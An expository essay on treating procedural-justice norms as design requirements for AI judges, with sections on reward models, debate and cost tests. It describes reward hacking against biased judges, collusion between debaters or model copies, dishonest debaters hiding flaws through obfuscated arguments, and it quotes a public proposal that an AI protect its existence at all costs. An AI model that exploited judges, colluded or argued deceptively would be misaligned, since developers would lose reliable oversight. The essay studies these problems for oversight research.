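# Procedural Justice Norms as Design Requirements for AI Judges

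## AI judges and the norms of fair adjudication

An AI judge is an AI model that scores, ranks or accepts the output of another AI model. Most AI judges are large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots, or models built from them. Developers use AI judges to train new models and evaluate finished ones, because people are too slow and too expensive to grade so many answers. The model whose answers the judge grades is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the rule a system follows to choose its actions.

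AI judges make mistakes, and a policy that trains against a judge for long enough can learn to exploit them. Courts face a similar problem, since their judges are also fallible and their evidence comes largely from parties who want to win. Lawyers have developed procedural norms to deal with this: the judge hears both sides, gives reasons, and withdraws from any case in which they have a stake, and a second court can change the result. Procedural justice is fairness in how a decision is made, as opposed to fairness in the outcome. Treating its norms as design requirements for AI judges means asking which part of a grading system would carry out each norm, and whether adding that part improves the grades.

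### What an AI judge does

The usual name for the practice, LLM-as-a-judge, comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. Unlike a multiple-choice test, these requests have no answer key that a program can check. Older automatic measures score a text by its similarity to a reference text, so they help little when a request has many good replies and no reference. The researchers still trusted human ratings as the standard, but collecting them was slow and expensive, so they gave a strong LLM the question and the answers and asked it for a verdict.

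Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of the field, write the judge as a function. With J for the judge, it looks like this:

(Y, E, F) = J(T, C, X, R)

An AI judge's inputs are the type of evaluation T, the criteria C, the item to grade X and, where one exists, a reference answer R. Its outputs are the result Y, an explanation E and feedback F on how to improve the item, though few judges produce all three. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for AI judges, includes one design that asks an LLM only which of two responses it prefers, and another in which the LLM writes its own answer, then analyses both responses, then decides. It also covers reward models, which return only a number for each response.

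The type T determines whether the judge grades a single answer (pointwise), picks the better of two or declares a tie (pairwise), or ranks a whole set at once (listwise). Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, so ten answers make 45 pairs. Pointwise scoring requires fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

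The modes need not agree with each other. A judge can give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees them together. It can also prefer a first answer to a second and the second to a third without preferring the first to the third. Li and colleagues count such inconsistencies among the reasons to doubt the reliability of these judges.

### From prompt to verdict to training update

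*FairJudge* (2026) notes that AI judges are used both to evaluate models and to train them on preferences. Their verdicts have the most direct effect in training. A sample question from Zheng and colleagues' test set is to find f(2) given f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. The answer is 32 − 18 − 14 = 0.

Suppose the policy produces two answers to this prompt. Answer A has two lines of working and gives 0. Answer B is a page long. It restates the problem, explains what a polynomial is, miscalculates 9 × 2 as 16 and gives 2. The right verdict is clear, though a short program could mark this pair without an AI judge.

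A pointwise judge reads the question and answer A, and gives it, say, 9 out of 10. In a separate call it gives answer B a 4. These scores become rewards. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters, written θ, so that answers with high rewards become more probable. In its simplest form the update is

Δθ = η × Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇θ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the prompt, yᵢ is one of the answers, rᵢ is its score and r̄ is the average score. π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the policy assigns to that answer, and its gradient ∇θ points in the direction that makes the answer more likely. The step size η is small. With scores of 9 and 4, the average is 6.5, so answer A enters the sum with a weight of +2.5 and answer B with −2.5. On the next similar question, the policy is slightly more likely to write something like A.

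If the judge had given B the 9 and A the 4, the same formula would have pushed just as hard towards the long wrong answer, because it doesn't account for whether a score is correct. Working systems average over many prompts and usually add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. One bad verdict therefore does little harm, but an error the judge repeats across thousands of prompts can do much more.

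Pairwise verdicts take a longer route. A judge, human or AI, compares many pairs, and developers then fit a reward model r to the choices. A common assumption is that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than the other answer, it has a 73% chance of being chosen, and a three-point lead raises that to 95%. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The resulting reward model learns from comparisons but gives each answer its own score. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

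In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a reward model is trained on their choices. People cannot judge answers fast enough to keep up with training, so an AI judge, the reward model, scores the policy's answers even in RLHF. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model also replaces the human judges. It either compares the answers, often using a list of written principles as criteria, or scores them directly.

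### Debates and evaluations

In a debate, two models argue before a judge, who decides between them. One might argue that f(2) is 0 and the other that it is 2. The first can point to the line where its opponent wrote 9 × 2 = 16, so the judge only has to check one multiplication instead of a page of work. A judge who could not have solved a problem may still be able to tell which of two objections is valid. This makes debate a method of scalable oversight, which aims to let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable system. When debate is used for training, the winner's gain typically equals the loser's loss.

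The usual one-sided comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, possibly a wrong one, and no opponent replies. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) have LLMs judge hard legal questions, and they call the setting with two competing advocates trilateral and the one with a single persuader bilateral. A critic is an intermediate case, in which a model examines another model's answer and tells the judge what is wrong with it, without having to defend an answer of its own.

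Zheng and colleagues proposed their judge for evaluation. Their test set, MT-bench, has 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing and roleplay to mathematics and coding. In the pointwise version, the judge grades each turn on a ten-point scale, and a model's score is the average of its 160 grades. The grades are not used to update the model, so a mistaken grade misleads the people who read the score but does not change the model. They may release the worse of two versions, or trust a model they should have held back. If developers keep whichever version scores highest, however, the judge's errors can still affect what they build.

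### Bias, exploitation and collusion

A judge is biased when something that should not matter, such as an answer's order, length or authorship, systematically affects its verdicts. If a judge scores answer B above answer A because B is longer, it shows what Zheng and colleagues call verbosity bias. They use "position bias" for the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, and they also ask whether judges favour their own writing. Because these effects are systematic, they push the average verdict in one direction however many cases the judge decides, whereas random errors tend to cancel out.

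Exploitation, often called reward hacking, occurs when a policy learns to use a judge's errors to win reward without doing the task better. If a judge that favors longer answers supplies the rewards for a few thousand updates, the policy learns to write longer answers. Its scores rise, but the share of correct answers stays the same. This requires no intention to cheat, since the update formula makes whatever scored well more probable. A researcher can measure a judge's bias on a fixed set of old answers, but can observe exploitation only after a policy has had the chance to adapt to the judge. By then, the policy's answers may look quite different from those in the set.

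Collusion is coordination between a judge and a party, or between opposing parties, that defeats the purpose of the judging. For example, two debaters might each have a serious mistake in their case and not point out the other's. The judge then picks a winner based on an exchange about minor points, without seeing either mistake. A reward that one side can gain only if the other loses should discourage this, but experiments are needed to test whether it does in practice. Two copies of one model might also collude without communicating, because they behave alike.

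### The norms and where they come from

English law uses the term natural justice for two rules. *Audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side", requires that every litigant have the opportunity to state and defend a case. *Nemo iudex in causa sua* means that no one should be a judge in their own cause. Eliot (2020), in *An Impact Model of AI on the Principles of Justice*, takes this wording from Richard Susskind's book on online courts. Susskind adds the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment.

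The first rule covers more than a right to speak. Suttle and Lillis quote the legal scholar Peter Cane, whose list of what a fair hearing includes has the right to cross-examine witnesses and the right to a decision based only on material the parties could see and answer. In a 1962 Malayan case, the officer who decided disciplinary charges against a public servant, Surinder Singh Kanda, had access to a damaging report that Kanda never received. The Privy Council in London held that this denied Kanda a reasonable opportunity to be heard.

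The judge must also be open to changing their mind, or the hearing is a formality. But Suttle and Lillis note that a judge who sides with whichever advocate is more skilful is a bad judge, as is one whom no argument moves. An AI judge could have either fault, and a design that fixes one could easily make the other worse.

Pointwise grading fits this rule badly. The judge sees a single answer from a policy whose reward depends on the verdict, and no one argues against that answer, as in a trial where only one side has a lawyer.

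The rule against judging one's own cause is stricter than a ban on biased judges, because it can disqualify a judge without proof of bias. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), a landowner had lost to a canal company before the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, and then discovered that Cottenham owned shares in it. The shares disqualified Cottenham automatically, whether or not they had influenced his decision. In 1999 the House of Lords extended automatic disqualification to an interest that was not financial. It set aside its own ruling on the extradition of Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator, because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, chaired a charity controlled by Amnesty International, which had joined the case.

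When a judge's connection to a case is looser than a direct stake, English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. Under the necessity exception, a judge who would otherwise be disqualified may hear the case if nobody else has the authority to do so. An AI model owns no shares, so its nearest equivalent to a stake is having to judge an answer that it or a closely related model wrote. A similar necessity arises if every model capable of grading a hard answer is related to the one that wrote it.

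The duty to give reasons is less well established. English common law imposes no general duty on public authorities to explain their decisions. Article 6(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing, does require a reasoned judgment, partly so that the person affected can decide whether to appeal. In English law, statutes create the right of appeal, meaning review of a verdict by a second judge who can change it. These norms depend on one another. Dimes got Cottenham's decision set aside by appealing to the House of Lords, and a losing party who has never seen the reasons for a verdict has little to argue on appeal.

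Psychologists came at procedure from another direction, by asking what people regard as fair. Gerald Leventhal studied how groups allocate rewards and resources, and in work published in 1980 gave six criteria for a fair procedure:

- Consistency: the procedure works the same way for different people and at different times.
- Bias suppression: neither self-interest nor fixed preconceptions drive the decision.
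- Accuracy: the decision rests on good information.
- Correctability: someone can modify or reverse a bad decision.
- Representativeness: the procedure takes account of the concerns and values of the groups it affects.
- Ethicality: the procedure respects basic moral standards, for instance by avoiding deception.

Later reviews present the criteria a little differently. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, cite a version by Leventhal, Jurgis Karuza and William Fry whose second criterion is acting without self-interest, which is close to the rule against judging one's own cause. *Organizational Justice*, a review of research on fairness, lists five of the six criteria and leaves out representativeness. For an AI judge, consistency is probably the easiest to test, since a developer can run the same case twice. Representativeness is harder to assess because it depends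 on whose preferences went into the criteria or the training data.

In 1978, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker proposed a theory of which procedure suits which dispute, which Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* sets out in detail. Thibaut and Walker distinguish decision control, which is how far the disputants can dictate the outcome on their own, from process control, which is control over developing and selecting the information the decision will rest on. In an inquisitorial procedure, typical of continental Europe, the tribunal holds both. In an adversarial procedure, typical of England and the United States, the tribunal keeps decision control but gives the parties much of the process control.

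These terms apply to AI judges. A judge that runs the code or looks up the sources itself is inquisitorial. Debate is adversarial, and consultancy gives one party most of the process control. A policy exploits the judge when it gains decision control that nobody meant it to have.

Thibaut and Walker's advice is a problem for anyone who hopes to use debate to find the truth. They distinguished cognitive conflicts, which are about truth (science is the model case), from conflicts of interest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They recommended inquisitorial procedures for cognitive conflicts, because a single disinterested investigator can follow one strategy in searching for evidence, while interested parties may supply biased information. They recommended adversarial procedures for conflicts of interest, among which they counted all legal cases. Sevier thinks this category is far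 too broad, since a murder trial in which nobody knows who did it is mostly about a fact.

Thibaut and Walker's theory recommends an inquisitorial judge for cognitive conflicts, which they define as disputes over fact in which the correct answer benefits everyone involved. The value of f(2) is a fact, but a policy in training doesn't need the correct answer to benefit, because a wrong answer that the judge accepts earns as much reward as a right one. AI judging therefore combines a question of truth with parties whose rewards conflict. Thibaut and Walker thought such mixed disputes were rare and proposed a two-stage procedure for them, first to find the truth and then to decide the just outcome. The second stage has no obvious use when the developer wants only a correct grade, so their theory leaves open whether an opponent helps an AI judge or merely supplies it with more persuasive errors.

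Each of the four legal norms corresponds to a definite change in the judge function J given earlier.

| Norm | What a court does | Counterpart in an AI judge | Change to J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the other side | Lets each party present a case and answer the evidence against it | A critic or an opposing debater | An argument against the item X joins the inputs |
| No one judges their own cause | Removes a judge who has a stake in the case (recusal) | Exclusion of the policy and of related models from judging | Fewer models may serve as J |
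| Give reasons | Issues a reasoned judgment | A written rationale for the verdict | The explanation E becomes compulsory |
| Allow appeal | Lets a second court change the verdict | Review by another judge with power to change the verdict | A second judge examines the item X and the first result Y, and returns a final result |

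## Which purposes of fair procedure carry over to AI judges

Each of the four legal norms has a place in the judge function J, but a norm can fit there without being useful. Courts hear both sides because a hearing helps the judge get the answer right, shows respect for the litigant, and makes people more willing to accept the result. A developer who copies a hearing into a grading system has to implement the whole procedure but may gain only the accuracy.

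### Procedure as a means and as an end

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, sort theories of procedure by whether they treat procedure as a means to something else. Their paper is about AI tools that assist human judges, but the classification also works for AI judges.

On an instrumental theory, a procedure is only as good as its results. The American legal scholar Richard Posner put this in economic terms in 1973, defining the best procedure as the one with the lowest sum of error costs (from wrong decisions) and direct costs (from running the procedure). The philosopher Ronald Dworkin also valued procedure for its results, but thought a litigant with the law on their side had a right to win even if society was worse off. In his view, savings elsewhere cannot cancel the moral harm of a wrong verdict. He did not claim that litigants have a right to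 the most accurate procedure possible, and left it to democratic politics to decide how much to spend on accuracy.

In non-instrumental theories, the procedure itself has value. Dignitarians hold that courts owe people a hearing because they are free and rational agents, even when it won't change the outcome. Relational theorists argue that a demeaning procedure harms people whatever the verdict, because their self-respect depends partly on how institutions treat them.

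These theories can differ on what a norm requires. Suppose an AI system gives a plausible explanation that doesn't describe how it actually reached its output. Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that a dignitarian could accept this, because it gives the litigant something to dispute and human judges' real motives are hidden too. Such an explanation is much less useful to someone looking for errors, who may spend time on factors that barely affected the result.

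Accuracy carries over to AI judges with little change. Posner's rule does not require the party to be a person, and a developer has an obvious interest in correct grades. Dworkin's version is harder to transfer, because a policy has no evident right to the reward for a correct answer. A developer can therefore make trade-offs that Dworkin would forbid a court, such as accepting more errors on easy questions in exchange for better judging of hard ones.

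### Respect for the party

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined adjudication by how the affected party takes part, namely by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a favourable decision. He thought that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys adjudication itself. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) infer from this that automated adjudication is an oxymoron if machines cannot respond to reasons.

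Pointwise grading isn't adjudication by Fuller's definition, because the policy submits an answer and never argues for it. Debate comes closer to meeting the definition. Fuller's condition also suggests a test of accuracy. A developer can replace a sound argument with a bad one of the same length and see whether the verdict changes. If it never does, the quality of the argument isn't affecting the verdict.

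Another legal philosopher, Jeremy Waldron, argues that legal procedure treats people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. Philosophers dispute whether an AI model has such a view, or can be wronged at all, and designing a grading system won't settle that. Even if models can be wronged, debate would be an odd way to respect them, because the developer often assigns the sides and a debater may have to defend an answer it would not have given. If models do have interests that matter morally, how developers train and use them is probably a more pressing question than whether they get to answer a critic.

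*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on using legal rules, methods and structures to design AI systems, and notes that none of this requires giving AI systems legal rights. A developer can build in a right of reply purely because replies contain information. But when a person wrote the item, such as a job application or a student's essay, an AI judge that scores it decides something about a human being, and the dignitarian and relational theories apply in full.

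### Acceptance, and two experiments on robot judges

Psychologists have found that litigants who think they received a fair procedure are more likely to accept the tribunal's decision, and that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. A model in training doesn't have to accept a verdict for the update to change its parameters. The people whose acceptance matters are those who will live with the trained model, but they are not parties before the AI judge, and most of them will never see one of its verdicts.

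Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on how people regard a machine that judges a person. In September 2020, 1,710 US adults each read one story about John Smith, who lost in every version. He failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, was refused bail on a drugs charge, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether Smith had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. In the algorithm's hearings, Smith spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Interpretable decisions followed a flowchart, so others could work out how changing one factor would have changed the result.

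Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants.

| Change to the story | Effect on rating, first experiment | Effect on rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Smith has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The decision is interpretable | +0.305 | +0.295 |

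The gap between human and machine judges did not differ significantly across the three stories, although the stakes ranged from the price of a camera to ten years in prison. Chen and colleagues enlarged the second experiment to test whether a hearing matters less when the judge is a machine, and found no significant difference. In that experiment, an algorithm with a hearing and an interpretable decision scored about as well as a human with neither, a result they call algorithmic offsetting.

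They also estimated why people rated the algorithm as less fair. Lower expectations of its accuracy explained 29.3% of the gap, and doubts about its thoroughness explained another 27.3%. The belief that it understood Smith's perspective less well explained 12.0%, and the sense that he had less of a voice explained only 2.0%. These estimates assume that no unmeasured trait of the participants shaped both their beliefs and their fairness ratings, which is a strong assumption that cannot be tested with the data. If the estimates are roughly right, people object to a machine judge mainly because they expect it to do the job badly, and making it demonstrably accurate would also make it more acceptable.

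The ratings don't show whether a hearing improves verdicts, because Smith lost in every version. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could offer long hearings that never affect the outcome, or soothing explanations that are false. A developer who evaluated procedural steps by public approval might keep such hearings and explanations. The participants were also American bystanders reading about one man's case, so their ratings may not apply to people using a chatbot that an AI judge helped to train.

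Acceptance of a trained model may depend more on who wrote the judge's criteria than on how the judge works. Kolt and colleagues complain that companies mostly write the criteria with little public input. One exception is Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 1,000 US adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The proposals included "The AI must protect its existence at all costs", along with pairs that contradicted each other. Sorting these out is part of making the rules, and adding a critic or a second judge at the grading stage does not help.

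### The case for borrowing from law

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between models and judges. A judge finds patterns in past cases and extends them to a new one, and a language model does something similar with its training data and a new prompt. When the patterns support several answers, both need something more, such as principles, to choose between them. Caputo means models in general, including chatbots, but the comparison fits an AI judge better because it applies criteria to a particular item and its verdicts influence later behaviour, much as precedents do.

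Kolt and colleagues describe three ways to use law in AI design: as a source of rules for AI systems to follow, as a source of methods for interpreting rules, and as a structural blueprint. Procedural norms belong to the third. Reason-giving, for example, partly makes up for the public's inability to watch officials in real time, and a developer is similarly unable to watch an AI judge that issues thousands of verdicts an hour. Kolt and colleagues present law as a lower bound that complements other methods, and they attribute its advantages mainly to its public legitimacy. A grading system does not acquire that legitimacy by copying the form of a trial, so the case for borrowing procedure has to rest on the claim that it works.

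Evidence law supplies the most specific rules. American courts admit relevant evidence by default, and many exceptions guard against the weaknesses of whoever decides the facts, usually a jury. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading or unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. Other rules limit second-hand statements and the use of a person's character to show that they acted accordingly.

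Debate also has skilled advocates and a judge whom they might mislead. A developer could train debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument, or have another model remove those arguments before the judge sees them. Such a filter could be stricter than courtroom rules, since jurors sometimes hear a remark before anyone tells them to ignore it.

Two research projects have collected data rather than only drawing analogies. He and colleagues took 56 principles from the "constitution" Anthropic used to train its Claude models, and had five open-weight models judge whether chatbot responses complied with each. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then gave the models instructions based on the canons courts use to interpret statutes, such as reading a rule narrowly or in light of its purpose.

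They measured disagreement by entropy, where P(y) is the share of judges returning verdict y:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

With logarithms to base 2, the entropy D is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. On the five most disputed principles, judges without interpretive instructions had the highest or nearly the highest average entropy. The instructions that helped varied by principle. Developers want more than agreement, since five judges can agree on a wrong reading.

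*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines the freedom that annotators, human or machine, have in choosing the better response. The researchers checked pairs of responses against 21 principles. If at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, they counted that as a consensus and called a choice against it arbitrary. Human annotators chose against the consensus in 28.9% of such cases in one dataset and 14.4% in another. Two reward models trained on the same human choices did so about 22% and 13% of the time.

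These figures need some care because neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the researchers used a list from elsewhere. They also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to decide which response each principle favoured. When they tested GPT-4o as an annotator, its arbitrariness rate was below 1%, which mostly shows that it agrees with itself. Some of the humans' apparent arbitrariness may also be disagreement with GPT-4o. Even so, the project turned the legal idea of unaccountable discretion into a number that people can try to reduce.

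### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Courts depend on procedure partly because they cannot test their judges. Chen and colleagues quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan's point that nobody can reliably check a human judge for racial bias by repeating a case with only the defendant's race changed. A developer can run this test on an AI judge as often as the budget allows. They can also copy the judge, rerun a case with the answers in a different order, and grade the verdicts against known answers.

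The argument for some strict rules is weaker for AI judges because their bias can be easier to measure. Automatic disqualification meant that no one had to investigate whether Lord Cottenham's shares had swayed him, and an investigation would probably have settled nothing. With an AI judge, a developer can change the stated author of an answer and count how many verdicts change. Where bias is this easy to measure, measuring it may be better than banning every judge that might have it.

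An AI judge can be tested against known answers only where such answers exist, but scalable oversight is meant for questions that people cannot reliably check. A judge that marks school algebra perfectly may still fail on a research proof. Procedure is therefore most needed on the questions where it is hardest to confirm that it works. Researchers can partly address this by testing a weak judge on questions that experts have already answered, but they have to assume that what helps there will also help on harder questions.

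A second difference is that a policy in training adapts to its judge far more thoroughly than a litigant does, because the verdicts change its parameters. Litigants adapt too, and Chen and colleagues imagine a driver who paints a red car black after learning that the robot judge gives flashier cars heavier fines. The trouble there comes from judging by a proxy, since a driver who slowed down instead would be obeying the law. Publishing reasons is usually a virtue in a court, but in training it could show the policy more exactly where the judge makes mistakes.

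Errors can also spread faster through AI judges than through precedent. Buyl and colleagues note that precedents develop case by case, which leaves time for review and correction, whereas developers can replicate an AI model's reading of a principle across millions of interactions at once.

Many legal rules serve ends other than truth, and some work against it. Lawyer–client privilege keeps out evidence that may be relevant and reliable, to protect the relationship. Time limits on claims provide finality. In criminal trials, the high standard of proof allows more wrongful acquittals so that there are fewer wrongful convictions. An AI judge has no use for privilege, but it may need something like a standard of proof. For example, a developer might rather reject several safe answers than accept one that helps somebody build a weapon.

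### A cost test for each added step

American constitutional law has a test for how much procedure is enough. In March 1972 a state agency sent a questionnaire to a man named Eldridge, who had received disability benefits since 1968. After reading his replies and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, the agency wrote to him that his disability had ended, gave reasons, and invited him to send more information. He disputed the finding in writing, but his benefits stopped. Eldridge argued that he should have had an oral hearing first. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court had required such hearings before officials ended welfare payments, and the lower courts agreed with Eldridge.

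In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts, with two justices dissenting. It weighed three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure and the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. The Court reasoned that a disabled worker was likely to be in less desperate need than a welfare recipient, and would get back pay if the decision proved wrong. The decision usually turned on medical reports, which an oral hearing would do little to improve. Eldridge could also see the evidence and answer it in writing, and he could still get a full hearing later. The Court added that a court-style hearing is not always the most effective way to decide.

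The U.S. Supreme Court gave no formula, but its factors fit Posner's rule. Let p₀ be the probability of a wrong verdict under the present procedure, p₁ the probability with an extra step, H the harm per error and c the cost of the step per case. The expected cost is p₀H without the step and p₁H + c with it, so the step is worth adding when

(p₀ − p₁) × H > c

In an example with invented numbers, an AI judge that accepts or rejects answers is wrong in 12% of cases, and adding a critic would reduce that to 9% at a cost of $0.02 per case. If each error does $0.50 of harm, the critic saves 0.03 × $0.50 = $0.015 per case, which is less than it costs, so the developer would lose $500 over 100,000 cases. If the verdicts decide whether to release a model, and each error does $40 of harm, the same critic saves $1.20 per case, far more than it costs.

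A developer can also use the critic selectively. Suppose the judge reports low confidence in a fifth of the cases, and the critic lowers the error rate in those cases from 35% to 25%. Even at $0.50 per error, the critic saves an average of $0.05 per case and costs $0.02. Using it on only those 20,000 cases produces a $600 gain instead of the $500 loss. The justices reasoned similarly when they compared whole classes of decisions and asked where a hearing would help most.

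Overall accuracy can improve while the total harm from errors increases. Suppose the 12% consists of 8% wrong acceptances and 4% wrong rejections, and the critic changes these to 4% and 5%. The total error rate falls to 9%, but if a wrong rejection does more than four times the harm of a wrong acceptance, the critic increases the total harm, even without counting the cost of running it. A critic that finds fault with everything could easily have this effect.

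The harm per error is also hard to estimate in training, because a hundred errors that all favour the same trick do more damage than a hundred random ones. The formula also leaves out everything dignitarians care about, which is a serious objection to using it in decisions about people's benefits but a weaker one when the party is a policy in training.

### From a norm to a testable requirement

To test "hear the other side," a developer needs a baseline, a metric, and a result that would count as failure. A judge with a critic uses more computation than one without, so the fair baseline is a judge that uses the same extra computation to review the case a second time. Otherwise the developer may credit the opposing argument with a gain that came from the extra computation.

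| Norm | Baseline | Metric | Failure condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the other side | The same judge with equal computation and no critic | Share of correct verdicts on questions with known answers | The gain is smaller than c/H |
| No one judges their own cause | A judge that grades its own answers | Favour for those answers beyond their quality, and total errors | The favour persists in the replacement, or total errors rise |
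| Give reasons | The same judge giving only a verdict | Wrong verdicts that a reviewer catches | The reviewer catches no more than before |
| Allow appeal | The first verdict stands | Wrong verdicts corrected minus right verdicts overturned | The difference is zero or negative, or too small to cover the cost |

In the invented example, c/H is 0.02/0.50, or four percentage points, so a critic that gains three points fails if the developer uses it on every case. Setting this threshold before the test helps, because a three-point gain looks like a success to anyone who hasn't calculated the threshold.

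The test must also be large enough. With 500 separate questions for each version of the judge, the standard error of the difference between error rates of 12% and 9% is about 1.9 points, so chance could easily hide a real three-point gain. With 2,000 questions each, the standard error falls to about one point. Running both versions on the same questions usually gives a more precise comparison at the same cost. Courts can't do this when they change their rules.

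## Hearing both sides

A hearing improves an AI judge's verdicts only if the second party contributes something that the judge could not have got with less work by itself. The usual reason to expect this is that checking a mistake someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it, as the f(2) example illustrated.

### Finding a flaw and checking one

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out what a checker can achieve without an opponent. In one example, an LLM claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser tests the claim by comparing entries with fixed records of what each speaker and room requires. If the organiser checks one of J requirements at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. Each check is easy, but passing one is only weak evidence that the schedule has no conflicts.

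Suppose there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them. An organiser who never repeats a check must make 190 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict. Long reviews also make it more likely that a true claim will be rejected. If the organiser wrongly reports a conflict in one check out of a hundred, a perfect schedule has only a 15% chance of passing 190 checks (0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.15). An opponent who knows where the conflict is can point to it, so the organiser needs to make only one check.

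An opponent can save the judge from having to search for the flaw in an argument. This helps only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can recognise it, and neither is guaranteed.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a training proposal. Two models state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judges the debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

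Their first example is choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might change their mind after every statement, so the debate should end when one side has no reply left, not when the judge feels sure. The debaters follow a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments instead of listing all the merits of both places. If both play well, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

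A counting problem shows how much checking a single path can save. Say Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks for her counts in each half, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 above it. These add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks the upper half. She has to split that range too, and he again picks the part with the false count. After seven halvings she is claiming that 99 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 99 is 9 × 11. For a count up to a billion, about 30 halvings would be enough.

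Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. They replace the judge with a fast program H that returns true or false. A judge who can check a proposed answer x to a question q can settle questions of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) is true". With one reply allowed, the form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

so Alice wins if she has a statement x that survives every reply y that Bob could make. Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake in applying H.

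They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to name a digit from a few pixels. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

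These results depended on making the liar name a digit in advance, much as written pleadings make each party state its case before trial. Without that rule, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The experiment also favored the honest side because neither debater could lie about a pixel. And although the debaters knew more than the judge, their arguments were never too hard for the judge to follow.

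### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems before human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows how to factor it. A fast test shows that it has prime factors but doesn't reveal them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. They can only tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument.

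Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is the harder task. They were more worried by the physics arguments, which looked normal. The recipe for such an argument is to choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argue for it, and repeat. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has enough false premises to support it, and no single premise looks suspicious.

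They did find remedies for some other tricks. A debater may use an ambiguous word early on and later choose whichever meaning suits its argument. To prevent this, they save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, which the opponent can question later. The copy doesn't know how the debate went after that, so it can't fit its answer to the current dispute. A court can't do this with a human witness, who remembers what has happened since they testified. But this remedy works by exposing inconsistency, and a debater who honestly doesn't know where the flaw lies can still be consistent.

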